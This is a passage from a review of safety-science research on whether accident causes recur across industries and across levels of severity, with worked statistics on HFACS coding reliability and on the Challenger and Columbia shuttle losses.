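| Violation | Unsafe act | 27.2% |
| Inadequate supervision | Supervision | 25.5% |
| Organisational climate | Organisation | 8.9% |
| Failure to correct a known problem | Supervision | 5.6% |
| Supervisory violation | Supervision | 4.9% |
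| Adverse physiological state | Precondition | 3.4% |

These are the five highest figures and four of the five lowest. They seem quite different from Turner's and Reason's accounts of accidents, in which organisational failings are nearly always present. The AcciMaps in the same review show a similar pattern, with an average of 13.4 factors at the level of physical processes and people's actions, and 3.2 at the level of government. Hulme and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the information available to analysts more than how accidents happen. That seems likely, since many of the HFACS studies used database records, summaries or, in one case, insurance claims, and an insurance claim will rarely discuss the operator's safety culture.

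An earlier comparison, *Considering Trends Among Industrial Accidents* (Berry, Strongfellow and Shappell, 2009), collected HFACS results from seven data sources in five types of industry and calculated the percentage of each source's cases in each category. It also found that skill-based errors, which are slips and lapses in well-practised actions, were the most common type of unsafe act, and this was true in every industry.

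Skill-based errors are probably the best-supported recurring factor in the HFACS literature, which agrees with Irshad and Walsh's argument from psychology. They may be common partly because operators spend most of their time on routine actions, so they have far more opportunities to slip than to make a bad decision. Their frequency in accidents doesn't show that slips are especially dangerous, which would take a comparison with uneventful work. The category is also too broad to help a designer much. A miner who skips a step while isolating a conveyor and a pilot who forgets to lower the landing gear have both made skill-based errors, but the remedies are a lock for the miner and a warning horn for the pilot.

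Berry and colleagues had more trouble deciding whether industries differed. Some differences between pairs of sources were statistically significant in an ordinary test comparing two percentages, but none remained significant when they used a method that corrects for multiple comparisons. The correction was reasonable, because seven sources make 21 pairs, and comparing every pair on 19 categories would take nearly 400 tests. About 20 of those would be significant at the usual 5 percent level even if the industries were identical. But finding no significant differences doesn't prove that the industries are similar, particularly with so few sources.

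With more data, Hulme and colleagues found large differences. They compared ten aviation studies with the 12 studies from other industries:

| HFACS category | Gap between aviation and other industries |
|---|---|
| Organisational process | 24.4 percentage points |
| Technological environment | 21.4 |
| Organisational climate | 19.4 |
| Inadequate supervision | 17.4 |
| Planned inappropriate operation | 14.3 |

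With groups of 2,813 and 1,643 accidents, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about three percentage points. The gaps therefore reflect a real difference, but it could lie in the accidents, the reports or the analysts' habits. Four of the five gaps are in supervision and organisation, where theorists most expect industries to resemble each other. The "other industries" group is also unbalanced, with about 60 percent of its accidents coming from mining and about a quarter from a single study of Chinese railways.

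### Differences between accidents, or between investigations

*Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) Applications in Transportation Human Factors* (Lv, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail how industries differ. It is a narrative review of 15 years of work on aviation, rail, shipping and road traffic, and it pools no counts. It lists four patterns as common to all four sectors. One is that unsafe acts are frequent immediate causes of accidents, and that deficiencies in supervision and organisation often lie behind them. The other three concern research practice, such as the growing use of statistics and text mining.

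Their differences between sectors are more concrete:

- Rail studies emphasise supervision and coordination, because rail operations have centralised control.
- Maritime studies emphasise the environment and other preconditions, because seas vary and ships operate in isolation.
- Road studies emphasise driver behaviour, violations and decision errors.
- Aviation studies often find supervisory and organisational contributors, such as inadequate training and gaps in regulation, behind the errors of pilots and maintenance staff.

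The maritime difference is plausibly a real difference between accidents, since ships meet worse weather than trains. The road difference may partly reflect how accidents are investigated. Lv and colleagues say that organisational analysis of road accidents lags behind that in aviation and rail, probably because of how countries regulate roads and because nobody controls traffic centrally. Stanton's project is close to a test of this. Once his investigators were trained to look for causes at higher levels of the road system, they placed about half of the contributory factors above the driver, the vehicle and the road. Road collisions probably appear to be about drivers partly because police officers investigate the driver, while aviation boards investigate the airline.

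Other evidence also indicates that investigations differ in depth. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* sampled 377 incident reports from aviation, road vehicles, rail, energy and other sectors, and found more thorough causal analysis in aerospace, rail, power plants and the process industries than elsewhere. Stroeve (2023), in *Shield human factors taxonomy and database for learning*, cites a comparison in which maritime organisations were less mature than aviation organisations in handling human performance. He adds that shipping lacks sufficiently detailed public guidance for investigating human factors.

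Changes to the coding methods make comparison harder still. Eight of the 43 HFACS studies in Hulme and colleagues' review added a fifth level above the organisation, and one expanded the scheme to 28 categories. *A content analysis of contributory factors reported in serious incident investigation reports* (Dixon-Woods et al., 2022) examined 126 reports from one English hospital trust, using a version of HFACS modified to fit the data. It found unsafe actions in 79 percent of the incidents and preconditions for them in 72 percent. These results can't establish whether hospitals differ from mines, because the categories changed along with the industry. *Remixing Rasmussen* (Waterson, 2017) found significant variation among AcciMaps too.

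An unmodified aviation scheme forces hospital events into categories meant for cockpits, which can create false similarities between the two industries. Modifying the scheme makes it describe hospital events better but can create false differences. Read's *State of science: evolving perspectives on human error* makes the more general point that human error looks different depending on the model an analyst applies.

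### Reading the reports directly

Some researchers have compared investigation reports more directly, without using the two standard methods. In *Process safety incidents across 14 industries*, Bhusari, Goh and colleagues (2021) reviewed 81 severe incidents, mostly from this century, in industries that included farming, food, fireworks and mining as well as chemicals. They searched worldwide for incidents notable for deaths, damage or environmental harm, and generally chose at least three per industry. The most common contributing factors overall were safety culture, emergency preparedness and mechanical integrity (the soundness of equipment such as pipes, tanks and valves).

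These three factors deserve different amounts of confidence. Safety culture is so broad that almost any severe accident will provide evidence of it. Emergency preparedness mainly affects how much harm follows an accident. Because Bhusari and colleagues selected incidents for their severity, they were bound to include many with a poor emergency response, even if poor preparation does nothing to start fires or explosions. Mechanical integrity is the most useful of the three because it is narrow enough for a plant owner to act on, by inspecting pipes and replacing worn valves. It also has an obvious physical reason to recur, since metal corrodes in food factories as it does in refineries. It is close to what Toft and Reynolds called common-mode isomorphism, in which different industries share a component or material.

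The sample averages fewer than six incidents per industry, which is too few to establish how industries differ. If a factor contributed to half of all severe incidents in an industry, there would still be a one in eight chance that three of them chosen at random all lacked it.

In *Identifying pan-industry common contributors to major accident events*, Mitchell and Turnbull (2020), who both worked for Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, tried to avoid choosing a theory in advance. They argue that researchers usually analyse accidents through one discipline, such as engineering or psychology, and that the resulting schemes help a company only after it knows where its weakness lies. They therefore looked for common causal factors in reports by independent investigation agencies, regardless of industry or discipline. They cite investigations of events such as a gas well blowout, a ferry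 that broke away from its moorings, and an airliner that nearly landed on an occupied taxiway. These reports are more comparable in quality than a mixture of company records would be, but they cover only what each agency chose to investigate.

C. Michael Holloway, a NASA engineer, and Chris Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, classified the causes that official reports gave for selected American aviation accidents between 1996 and 2003. The reports attributed more of these accidents to human error than to any other factor, but many also mentioned management or regulation, usually as a contributory rather than primary cause. In a later study of ten years of American and Canadian maritime accidents, they concluded that direct human error accounts for a much smaller proportion of causes than the human factors literature often claims.

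Their work helps explain why the HFACS percentages conflict with the theorists' views. Researchers can draw different conclusions from the same reports, and both can be right, because they count different causes. Those who count only the primary cause in each report will conclude that operators' errors recur across transport, while those who also count contributory causes will conclude that weak management and regulation recur.

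### Challenger and Columbia

NASA lost two space shuttles 17 years apart, and the comparison between them is the best-known example of causes recurring inside one organisation.

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters, past a rubber seal and its backup. Under the design, gas was not supposed to cause any damage to the seals, but engineers had found such damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and again after later flights. Those shuttles all returned safely, and NASA came to treat a limited amount of damage as acceptable. The evening before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised against flying in the cold, but their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected.

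Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003 as it returned from orbit, again killing all seven people on board. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank had struck and damaged the left wing, and hot gas entered the wing during re-entry. The specification said that no debris should hit the shuttle, but foam had come off on most of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures. Those shuttles had returned safely too, and managers came to regard foam strikes as a maintenance matter. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests.

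The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in 2003 that NASA had not fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. An engineer who compared only the hardware would have found no repetition, because the Challenger accident began with rubber seals in a booster and the Columbia accident with foam on a tank. In the broadest terms, both accidents involved schedule pressure and a weak safety organisation, as very many accidents do.

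The useful similarity lies between those levels. In both cases the shuttle repeatedly failed to meet one of its design requirements, and NASA took each safe return as evidence that the failure was harmless. Engineers in any organisation can look for this pattern by listing the requirements that a system regularly fails to meet and asking what evidence, other than past luck, shows that each failure is tolerable. Outside NASA, the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft relied on past safe flights in the same way.

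An analyst using HFACS would probably code both losses as a failure to correct a known problem, a category that appeared in only 5.6 percent of accidents in the pooled studies. The figure may be low because investigators find this failure only when they have months to interview staff and read old memos, which they almost never have after a minor crash or a broken leg in a mine. That seems more likely than the failure being rare outside large organisations such as NASA.

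Two things limit the case as evidence. NASA accepted breaches of requirements and still flew 87 missions between the two accidents without losing a shuttle, so only a comparison group could show how much accepting them raised the risk. The accounts of the two accidents are also not independent. In a 1996 book, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called NASA's gradual acceptance of seal damage the normalisation of deviance. She later gave evidence to the Columbia board and helped it compare the accidents. Her explanation may well be correct for both, but investigators who already have an explanation of one accident are more likely to find it in the next.

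### Which factors recur, and how broadly described

| Factor | Evidence | Level of description | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based errors | Berry and colleagues, five industries; Hulme and colleagues, 53.5% of accidents | Human mechanism, broad | Recurs |
| Poor condition of equipment | Bhusari and colleagues, 14 industries; Stanton, vehicle maintenance | Technical mechanism, fairly specific | Recurs where there is similar equipment |
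| Safety culture | Bhusari and colleagues; a "culture" type in Stanton | Organisational, very broad | Recurs |
| Breached requirements accepted after safe outcomes | Challenger, Columbia, Nimrod | Organisational, fairly specific | Recurs, but in few cases |
| Inadequate supervision | Hulme and colleagues, 25.5% of accidents | Organisational, broad | Common, but aviation differs by 17.4 points |
| Organisational process | Hulme and colleagues | Organisational, broad | Aviation differs by 24.4 points |
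| Sea and weather conditions | Lv and colleagues | Physical conditions, broad | More prominent in shipping |
| Driver violations and decisions | Lv and colleagues | Human mechanism, broad | More prominent in road studies |
| Vehicle design, protective equipment | Stanton | Technical, fairly specific | Absent from two earlier schemes |

Broader categories in this table tend to recur across more industries, as the invented train and ship suggest, but there are exceptions. Organisational process is a very broad category, yet it differs sharply between aviation and other industries. Poor condition of equipment is fairly specific, yet it appears in many industries. For factors like this, a shared physical process explains the recurrence better than a broad classification does, and an engineer can check whether a new system has that process.

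### How much the studies overlap

The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many share authors, accidents or both. The same five people wrote the 73-article review and, with a sixth author, the merged AcciMap study. They also wrote *Complexity theory in accident causation* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues), which used AcciMaps of 11 catastrophes to look for general features of complex systems. Salmon or Waterson is an author of at least ten of the 20 AcciMap studies in the 73-article review. Shappell, who helped to create HFACS, co-wrote the 2009 comparison. Studies he wrote or co-wrote also supply 1,647 of the 4,456 accidents (37 percent) in Hulme and colleagues' pooled percentages.

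Researchers understandably tend to reuse methods they know well, and consistent coding makes accidents easier to compare. But if one group habitually describes accidents in a certain way, its descriptions will be similar even if another group would have described the same accidents differently.

Some accidents also appear more than once. Three of the 73 articles analyse the *Sewol*, a South Korean ferry that capsized in 2014, killing 304 people. The pooled HFACS figures include two papers by Li and Harris on the same 523 military aviation accidents, so those accidents count twice. Two papers on Australian rail accidents draw on the same agencies and years, so they probably include some of the same accidents.

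The main result holds despite the double counting of Li and Harris's accidents. Removing one copy of each would change the 53.5 percent figure for skill-based errors by at most about 7 points, so these errors would still be present in nearly half of the accidents or more. The double counting could distort the comparison between aviation and other industries more, because all 523 duplicates are in the aviation data and make up almost a fifth of it.

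Bhusari and colleagues have no members in common with these groups, and most of the industries they studied hardly appear in the other studies. Their finding on mechanical integrity is therefore among the more independent evidence that accident causes recur across industries, although their search for noteworthy incidents would have led them to famous disasters too.

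## Whether minor and serious accidents have the same causes

Serious accidents are rare, so most records in an accident database describe minor events. A company that wants to prevent its first fatal explosion may have thousands of reports of cuts, slips and near misses, but none of explosions. Those reports will help only if some of the events have the same causes as explosions, as the common cause hypothesis holds. Many reporting schemes are based on the assumption that it is true. In a doctoral thesis on near misses in healthcare and other industries, Woodier found that people often infer the benefits of studying near misses from the hypothesis, and that there is limited evidence that studying them has improved safety.

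### Heinrich's triangle

The hypothesis that minor and serious accidents have the same causes comes from H. W. Heinrich, an American with a background in insurance, who published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated from insurance claims that, of every 330 similar accidents, 1 causes a disabling injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers usually draw these figures as a triangle with the disabling injury at the top. Many concluded that reducing the accidents at the bottom would reduce those at the top in proportion.

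In the doctoral thesis *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, Wright (2002) points out that this conclusion requires a stable ratio, which nobody had demonstrated. Other researchers had found quite different ratios. Bird analysed about 1.75 million reports from 297 companies and counted 10 minor injuries and 600 incidents without visible damage for each serious injury. Ratios also differ between jobs. Railway maintenance workers, for example, are more likely to have a near miss or to die than to have a moderately severe accident.

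Heinrich also sorted 50,000 accidents by cause and reported that the main causes of harmless accidents and major injuries were, on average, identical. His method was weak by modern standards. He seems to have assigned all the causes himself, one per accident, and if an accident had several, he was supposed to choose the one easiest to prevent. Later editions of his book dropped the claim, and the 1980 edition, co-written by Petersen and Roos and published after Heinrich's death, rejected it. That edition gave the example of electricity, which accounted for 13 percent of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of lesser injuries.

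Wright argues that ratios have no bearing on causes, and that critics who used changing ratios to refute the common cause hypothesis were confused. This is mostly right but goes a little too far. Suppose that in some industry slips cause 990 minor injuries and one death, while electric shocks cause 10 minor injuries and one death. Each cause produces both minor injuries and deaths, so in one sense minor and fatal accidents have the same causes. But slips cause 99 percent of the minor injuries and only half of the deaths. If the industry eliminated slips, the ratio of minor injuries to deaths would drop from 500:1 to 10:1. The ratio would have stayed the same if slips had caused the same share of deaths as of minor injuries.

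A change in the ratio of minor to serious accidents is therefore some evidence against the claim that causes occur in the same proportions at every level of severity, but not against the claim that the same causes appear at every level. *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things That Kill People* (2024) reports that the rate of non-fatal injuries in American construction fell sharply between 2010 and 2021 while the death rate levelled off. Part of that fall may be due to companies reporting fewer of their minor injuries, which are easier to leave out of the records than deaths.

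American mining records give the triangle more support, since less serious incidents at a mine help predict deaths there in a later year. Minor incidents are therefore useful as a warning, but they may not have the same causes as the deaths. A badly run mine could have both slippery floors and weak roofs, and fixing the floors would not prevent a roof collapse.

### Wright's test on the railways

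Wright tested the claim about causes directly. She took 240 events from one British train company: 17 that killed or injured someone, 25 that only caused damage, and 198 near misses. She assigned 750 contributory factors to them from a list of 21 types, and then compared each type's share of the factors at the three levels of severity. Three types differed significantly:

| Factor type | Share of factors in deaths and injuries | Share of factors in near misses |
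|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| Knowledge-based errors | 10.2% | 2.3% |
| Training | 7.7% | 0.7% |

Knowledge-based errors are mistakes in working out what to do when no familiar rule applies. Two of the 21 types occurred too rarely to test, or not at all, and three of the remaining 19 differed significantly. Because the others did not, Wright concluded that her results gave the hypothesis "qualified support".

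Even those three differences may come from how people investigated the events. Managers examined the most serious events in depth through formal inquiries, whereas drivers reported near misses through a confidential scheme. Wright suggests that managers tend to look for faults in training and procedures, and that drivers may not notice their own knowledge-based errors.

The uneven investigations could also hide differences between minor and serious accidents. Wright compared each factor type's share of all factors, not its count, because deeper investigations find more factors. Events that killed or injured someone had 4.6 factors on average and near misses had 2.9, so a factor type with the same share in both groups was about 1.6 times as frequent per event in the serious group. She could not tell whether serious accidents have more causes or whether investigators only look harder for them.

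She also found no significant differences when she merged the types into four broad groups, using a threshold stricter than the usual 5 percent because she was making several comparisons. At the 5 percent level, two groups would have differed significantly, technical factors and a group that includes training and maintenance.

### Differences that the test could miss

As with Berry and colleagues' comparison of industries, the lack of a significant difference does not show that the groups are the same. Suppose lapses of attention really make up 10 percent of the factors in near misses and 20 percent of those in accidents that kill or injure. Wright had 572 factors from near misses and 78 from the serious group. If an analyst compares just these two groups, the standard error of the difference is about

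√(0.11 × 0.89 × (1/78 + 1/572)) ≈ 0.038,

where 0.11 is the combined share. Wright's threshold for individual errors was 0.625 percent, which corresponds to 2.73 standard errors, or about 10 percentage points. Since the true difference is also 10 points, the test would miss it about half the time. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, the factor would need a share of about 25 percent in the serious accidents, two and a half times its share in near misses.

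The real uncertainty is larger, because the 78 factors came from only 17 events and factors in the same event are not independent. For example, poor maintenance contributed to none of the 17. But if it contributes to 16 percent of such accidents, there is still about a one in twenty chance that a sample of 17 would include no example. Wright's results therefore make very large differences unlikely for common factors, but they do not rule out differences that would matter to a railway deciding what to fix first.

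A later test used Dutch data on trains that passed red signals. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) reported that accidents and near misses had the same patterns of causes. This is to be expected, because both begin with a train passing a red signal. Whether the train then hits anything depends largely on the track layout and on whether another train is in the way, and neither affects why the driver missed the signal. The result is good evidence that railways can learn about collisions from missed signals, but it does not show that they can learn about collisions from minor injuries, such as sprained ankles on platforms.

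### Near misses in French aviation

Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, looked at whole networks of factors instead of separate types. They used AcciMap to analyse 16 reports by the French civil aviation investigation bureau on serious near misses. They coded both contributory factors and protective factors, which helped to prevent an accident. They concluded that the results supported the common cause hypothesis, because the two kinds of factor were similar in average number and appeared at similar levels of the system.

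All 16 events were near misses, so the main comparison was between what went wrong and what went right in near misses. This comparison can show that near misses have causes at many levels, as accidents do in other AcciMap studies, but not that the causes are the same. Two events could each have ten factors spread over the same levels without sharing any. A similar spread is also likely because AcciMap traces every event up to the organisation.

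Thoroman and his co-authors themselves report that accidents, near misses and normal work may differ in the direction of the relationships between protective and contributory factors. If so, a database that only lists factors would leave out what distinguishes a near miss from an accident.

### Fatal and non-fatal accidents with the same hazard

Comparisons between kinds of hazard provide the most useful evidence against a general common cause hypothesis. In unpublished work that Wright describes, the safety researcher Hale found that nearly all the injuries that kept people off work at a Dutch chemical plant happened during activities such as walking around the site and using the stairs. Nobody could learn from these injuries how to prevent a toxic release. Winge and Albrechtsen (2018) compared 176 Norwegian construction accidents with other samples and likewise found that the mix of accident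 types changed with severity. They attributed this to differences in the work, the hazard and the amount of energy involved.

Bellamy tried to remove this problem by comparing fatal and non-fatal accidents with the same type of hazard. She used Storybuilder, a Dutch database that holds over 30,000 occupational accidents but only 330 major-hazard accidents in which dangerous substances escaped (Bellamy, 2018). In a 2015 study, she found that every cause of the fatal accidents also appeared in the non-fatal ones, though in different proportions. For example, ventilation had failed in 36 percent of fatal explosion accidents but in 13 percent of non-fatal ones.

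From those percentages, the odds that an explosion accident was fatal were nearly four times as high if the ventilation had failed. An engineer who studied only the non-fatal explosions would have found that ventilation matters but ranked it too low. Bellamy's result is probably the best guide to using minor accidents in a database, but her non-fatal accidents were also serious, so it provides little evidence about near misses or small cuts.

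An earlier Finnish comparison shows how much the conclusion can depend on what counts as "the same". In *Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents*, Salminen, Saari and colleagues (1992) compared 20 fatal accidents with 79 other serious ones and concluded that the causes differed. As Wright reports their figures, the biggest difference was in work habits, which made up 17 percent of the factors in non-fatal accidents and 11 percent in fatal ones. Organisational factors made up 7 percent in non-fatal accidents and 11 percent in fatal ones. Wright thought, from the same figures, that the two groups differed on only a few factors. Both descriptions are reasonable, because all 14 factors appeared in both groups but not in identical proportions.

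### Research on serious injuries and deaths

Large companies became interested in whether minor and serious accidents have the same causes when their minor injuries declined faster than their deaths. Krause (2010), in *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention*, separates three questions: whether serious injuries are rarer than minor ones, whether reducing minor injuries predicts fewer serious ones, and whether the two have similar contributory factors. According to ASSP's *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, seven multinational companies supplied two years of data, with 1,028 cases, for a study of serious injuries and fatalities. Safety+Health's *Safety Leadership* lists Exxon Mobil, Shell and Cargill among the organisations behind a study released in 2011, which concluded that serious injuries usually have different causes from less serious ones.

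Krause, quoted in ISHN's *Preventing serious injuries and fatalities*, says that only about 20 percent of the recordable injuries could have been serious. If that holds elsewhere, four out of five minor injuries in a company's records are of little use for preventing deaths, and including them would hide any resemblance between the remaining fifth and the fatal accidents.

The construction researchers behind *The Things That Hurt People* examined this possibility with a small blind test. Safety experts chose seven factors that they thought might distinguish serious accidents, and judged whether each was present in 38 North American cases without knowing the outcomes. The cases comprised 13 serious or fatal injuries, 12 potentially serious incidents and 13 minor injuries. Five of the factors were:

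| Factor | Serious | Potentially serious | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct controls missing | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| Work plan missing or not followed | 92% | 75% | 23% |
| Hazard poorly recognised | 92% | 92% | 54% |
| Workers had grown used to the risk | 77% | 75% | 85% |
| Resources unavailable | 23% | 17% | 23% |

A direct control is a safeguard against the source of energy that works even if someone makes a mistake. Only the first two factors differed significantly between serious and minor injuries, and none of the seven did between serious and potentially serious cases. The researchers concluded that companies can learn from incidents that could have been fatal how to prevent deaths, but that this requires a separate approach from preventing minor injuries.

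Their definitions produced part of this result. They counted a case as potentially serious only if it involved more than 1,500 joules of energy (about what an 80-kilogram person gains by falling 1.9 metres) and had no direct control, so the 100 percent in that column follows from the definition. They counted an injury as minor only if it involved less than 500 joules, and many hazards with so little energy need no special safeguard. Their definition of a work plan also included control measures, so the two factors that differed overlap.

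The match between serious and potentially serious cases has the same weakness as Wright's non-significant results. If a factor was present in 12 of the 13 serious cases, the test could detect a difference only if the factor was absent from at least six of the 12 potentially serious ones. The researchers calculated at least a 90 percent chance of detecting a real difference, but with so few cases, that figure can be correct only for a very large difference.

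Transfusion medicine provides some separate support for the same idea. Kaplan, Battles and Mercer, whose 1998 study Wright reviews, compared the causes of near misses and actual events in 371 reports. They found no significant difference for events that were or could have been harmful, but a clear difference for harmless events. They used broad categories of cause and a very strict threshold for significance, so the first result is only weak evidence that the causes are the same.

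### The version worth relying on

Heinrich's broad claim that minor and serious accidents have the same causes in the same proportions is probably false. But when two events involve the same hazard, and the milder one could easily have been serious, they usually have the same kinds of causes, though not necessarily in the same proportions. Cases of trains passing red signals fit this narrower claim well because chance largely decides the outcome. The explosions Bellamy studied fit it too, but failed ventilation can help turn a survivable explosion into a fatal one, so the proportions can differ.

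Using the narrower version requires deciding which minor events could have been serious, and this is difficult. When asked to rate the possible consequences, people who reported incidents to Wright's confidential scheme judged a third of the incidents potentially fatal. The reporters may have exaggerated to get attention, or imagined everything going wrong at once. The scheme's administrators then tried a rating system of their own, but it proved unreliable. A measure such as energy is more objective, but it works better for falls and moving machinery than for a wrong drug or a misread instruction.

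Even a well-sorted set of minor events is better for listing causes than for ranking them. A chemical plant operator can learn from small explosions that poor ventilation is a cause, but needs records of fatal explosions, or a physical model of how gas builds up, to decide how much to spend on ventilation.

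## How far the recorded causes can be trusted

The comparisons between industries, and between minor and serious accidents, depend on recorded causes. If two people would record different causes from the same report, a cause may recur in a database because it is on the analysts' list of possible causes, whether or not it was present in the accidents. Researchers can check this by giving several analysts the same accident. They test reliability, or how closely an analysis matches a repeat by the same person or someone else. They also test validity, or how closely the analysis matches the truth or the best available substitute.

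### Thirty analysts and one collision

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, tested the validity of AcciMap and two related methods, STAMP-CAST and AcciNet. STAMP-CAST treats an accident as a loss of control and sorts its causes into failures of control and feedback. AcciNet attaches causes to a network of the tasks that people and machines perform. Safety practitioners learned all three methods, and the researchers compared their analyses with an expert analysis. The methods achieved similar, moderate scores, which the researchers judged unsatisfactory. The expert analysis is also an opinion, so even a perfect match would have shown only that the practitioners and the experts reasoned alike.

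The follow-up, *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), used the same procedures to test whether analysts agree with each other and with themselves. Thirty practitioners in Queensland analysed a 2018 collision in Arizona in which an Uber automated vehicle killed a pedestrian. They spent an hour on each method and repeated everything four weeks later. The researchers gave them a list of causes, so they did not have to find any themselves. For AcciMap, they placed 37 factors on eight levels and then drew the links between the factors.

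The researchers scored each pair of analyses by treating one as a prediction of the other. An item in both was a hit (H), an item only in the first was a false alarm (FA), an item only in the second was a miss (M), and an item in neither was a correct rejection (CR). They combined the counts into a correlation coefficient:

(H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M))

Identical analyses score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The researchers regarded 0.8 as a strong correlation.

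| Method | Same analyst, four weeks apart (mean) | Different analysts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| STAMP-CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |

The right-hand column covers only ten of the more experienced participants, so the two columns are not strictly comparable.

Different analysts using AcciMap typically put 57 percent of the factors on the same level. This is well above the 12.5 percent expected from random placement on eight equally likely levels, but it means they disagreed about roughly 16 of the 37 factors. They agreed less on the links between factors, typically on 27 percent, and the same analyst reproduced only 36 percent of the links a month later. Stanton's finding that legislation had the most influence over other factors in road collisions depends on links of this kind.

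Agreement would probably have been lower if the participants had needed to find the causes themselves. But they had only about six hours of training, and most rated their expertise in these methods as low, so specialists might do better.

The study also summarises two earlier tests. Goncalves Filho, Jun and Waterson compared four independent analyses of the *Sewol* ferry disaster. The analyses that used STAMP-CAST shared 65 percent of their causal factors and those that used AcciMap shared 38 percent, but the overlap between analyses using different methods was as low as 8 percent. Igene, Johnson and Long gave three teams the same healthcare case to analyse with AcciMap. The teams drew 15, 31 and 21 links. They agreed less about organisational factors, where theorists most expect recurrence, than about people's actions and physical events.

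### Agreement beyond chance

Percentages of agreement can be misleading, because two analysts will agree on some reports by luck. Suppose that each reads the same 100 accident reports and marks "poor training" as present in 82 of them. They agree on 80 reports: 72 in which both mark it and 8 in which neither does. If each had chosen 82 reports at random, they would still have agreed on about 70, made up of 67 with the mark and 3 without. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

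κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two analysts agreed 80 percent of the time, but their kappa shows they achieved only a third of the possible improvement over chance. Of the 18 reports in which one analyst found no training problem, the other agreed about only 8. When analysts apply a label to nearly every accident, their raw agreement will always be high, so kappa matters most for the broad causes that seem to recur everywhere.

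### Agreement between HFACS coders

Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, gave 95 short statements of causes, taken from real reports in several sectors, to 125 people who had just finished a two-day HFACS course. Kappa was 0.79 for choosing among the four levels and 0.67 for choosing among the 19 categories. One common convention calls 0.67 "substantial" agreement, while a stricter one allows only tentative conclusions from it. The averages also hide large differences between categories:

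| HFACS category | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Failure to correct a known problem | 0.82 |
| Physical environment | 0.82 |
| Skill-based error | 0.56 |
| Supervisory violation | 0.53 |
| Inadequate supervision | 0.51 |
| Planned inappropriate operations | 0.49 |
| Decision error | 0.46 |

Three of the five most common categories in Hulme and colleagues' pooled HFACS figures, skill-based error, decision error and inadequate supervision, are also among the five that coders in this test applied least consistently. Coders usually recognised an operator's error as an unsafe act but disagreed about whether it was a slip or a bad decision. The pooled figures are therefore better evidence that operators' errors in general recur than that slips do.

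Coders disagreed much more about some statements, such as one describing a technical worker who lacked the skills the job required. Half of the coders called this a physical or mental limitation, 16 percent a problem of resource management, 15 percent inadequate supervision and 9 percent a skill-based error. Those categories are on four different levels of HFACS, so the same statement could lead a designer to recommend a different worker, a bigger budget, a better supervisor or more practice.

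Ergai's coders did not have to find the causes in a report. Ergai reviews a study by Olsen and Shorrock in which coders did have to find them, using a modified version of HFACS, and agreed on only about 40 percent. In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, Olsen (2011) found similarly low agreement, about 35 percent at the category level, among small groups of air traffic controllers and human factors specialists who had taught themselves the method.

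More detailed codes make agreement harder still. O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, tested the US military's version, which adds 147 detailed codes. After two hours of training in it, 123 naval aviators each coded one of two real accidents. They agreed well about codes that didn't apply, such as weather codes when weather played no part. But in the fixed-wing aircraft accident, seven codes were each chosen by at least half of the aviators who coded it, and none of the seven reached O'Connor's threshold for substantial agreement. Two experts had picked 21 codes for that accident, and the aviators matched them significantly more often than chance on six of those codes.

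Such a scheme can look reliable because coders easily agree on which codes don't apply. If two coders each choose 10 of the 147 codes and have only four in common, they still agree on 135 codes, or 92 percent, but kappa is only about 0.36. *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, a later test by O'Connor, Walliser and Philips, reported a mean kappa of 0.75 among 22 officers, again with high agreement about factors that had not contributed.

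HFACS's developers and the US Air Force have disagreed about what these results mean. In *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most reported acceptable reliability. Burnham (2017), of the Air Force Safety Center, replied that the review had relied too much on overall averages, and that five of the six studies designed to test agreement had found the scheme unreliable. He added that the Air Force had stopped coding two classes of ground accident for this reason. Shappell answered that the detailed codes were not part of HFACS, and that the military should have reduced their number instead of abandoning the framework.

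Burnham is right about the averages, and Shappell is right that the detailed codes are a separate problem. Ergai's results support Shappell's view for trained coders who work from ready-made statements, although Shappell was one of Ergai's advisers. In the tests, coders agreed less on the 19 categories than on the four levels, and less still on the detailed codes, but designers need detailed causes.

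### Errors that make industries look alike

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that combining unreliable analyses adds false findings along with true ones. In studies of recurrence, coding errors can also make industries look more alike than they are. Suppose that organisational factors make up 60 percent of all contributory factors in one industry and 20 percent in another. If analysts misclassify 30 percent of factors at random, whether organisational or not, they will record 54 percent in the first industry and 38 percent in the second. The recorded gap is then 16 points instead of 40, and collecting more accidents would make that figure more precise without correcting it.

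Random errors can make industries look more alike than they are. Systematic differences between analysts can make them look less alike, for example if one team codes all the aviation accidents and another codes all the mining accidents. Researchers could separate these effects by having every analyst code a mixed sample from both industries and having two analysts code each report.

### What investigators look for

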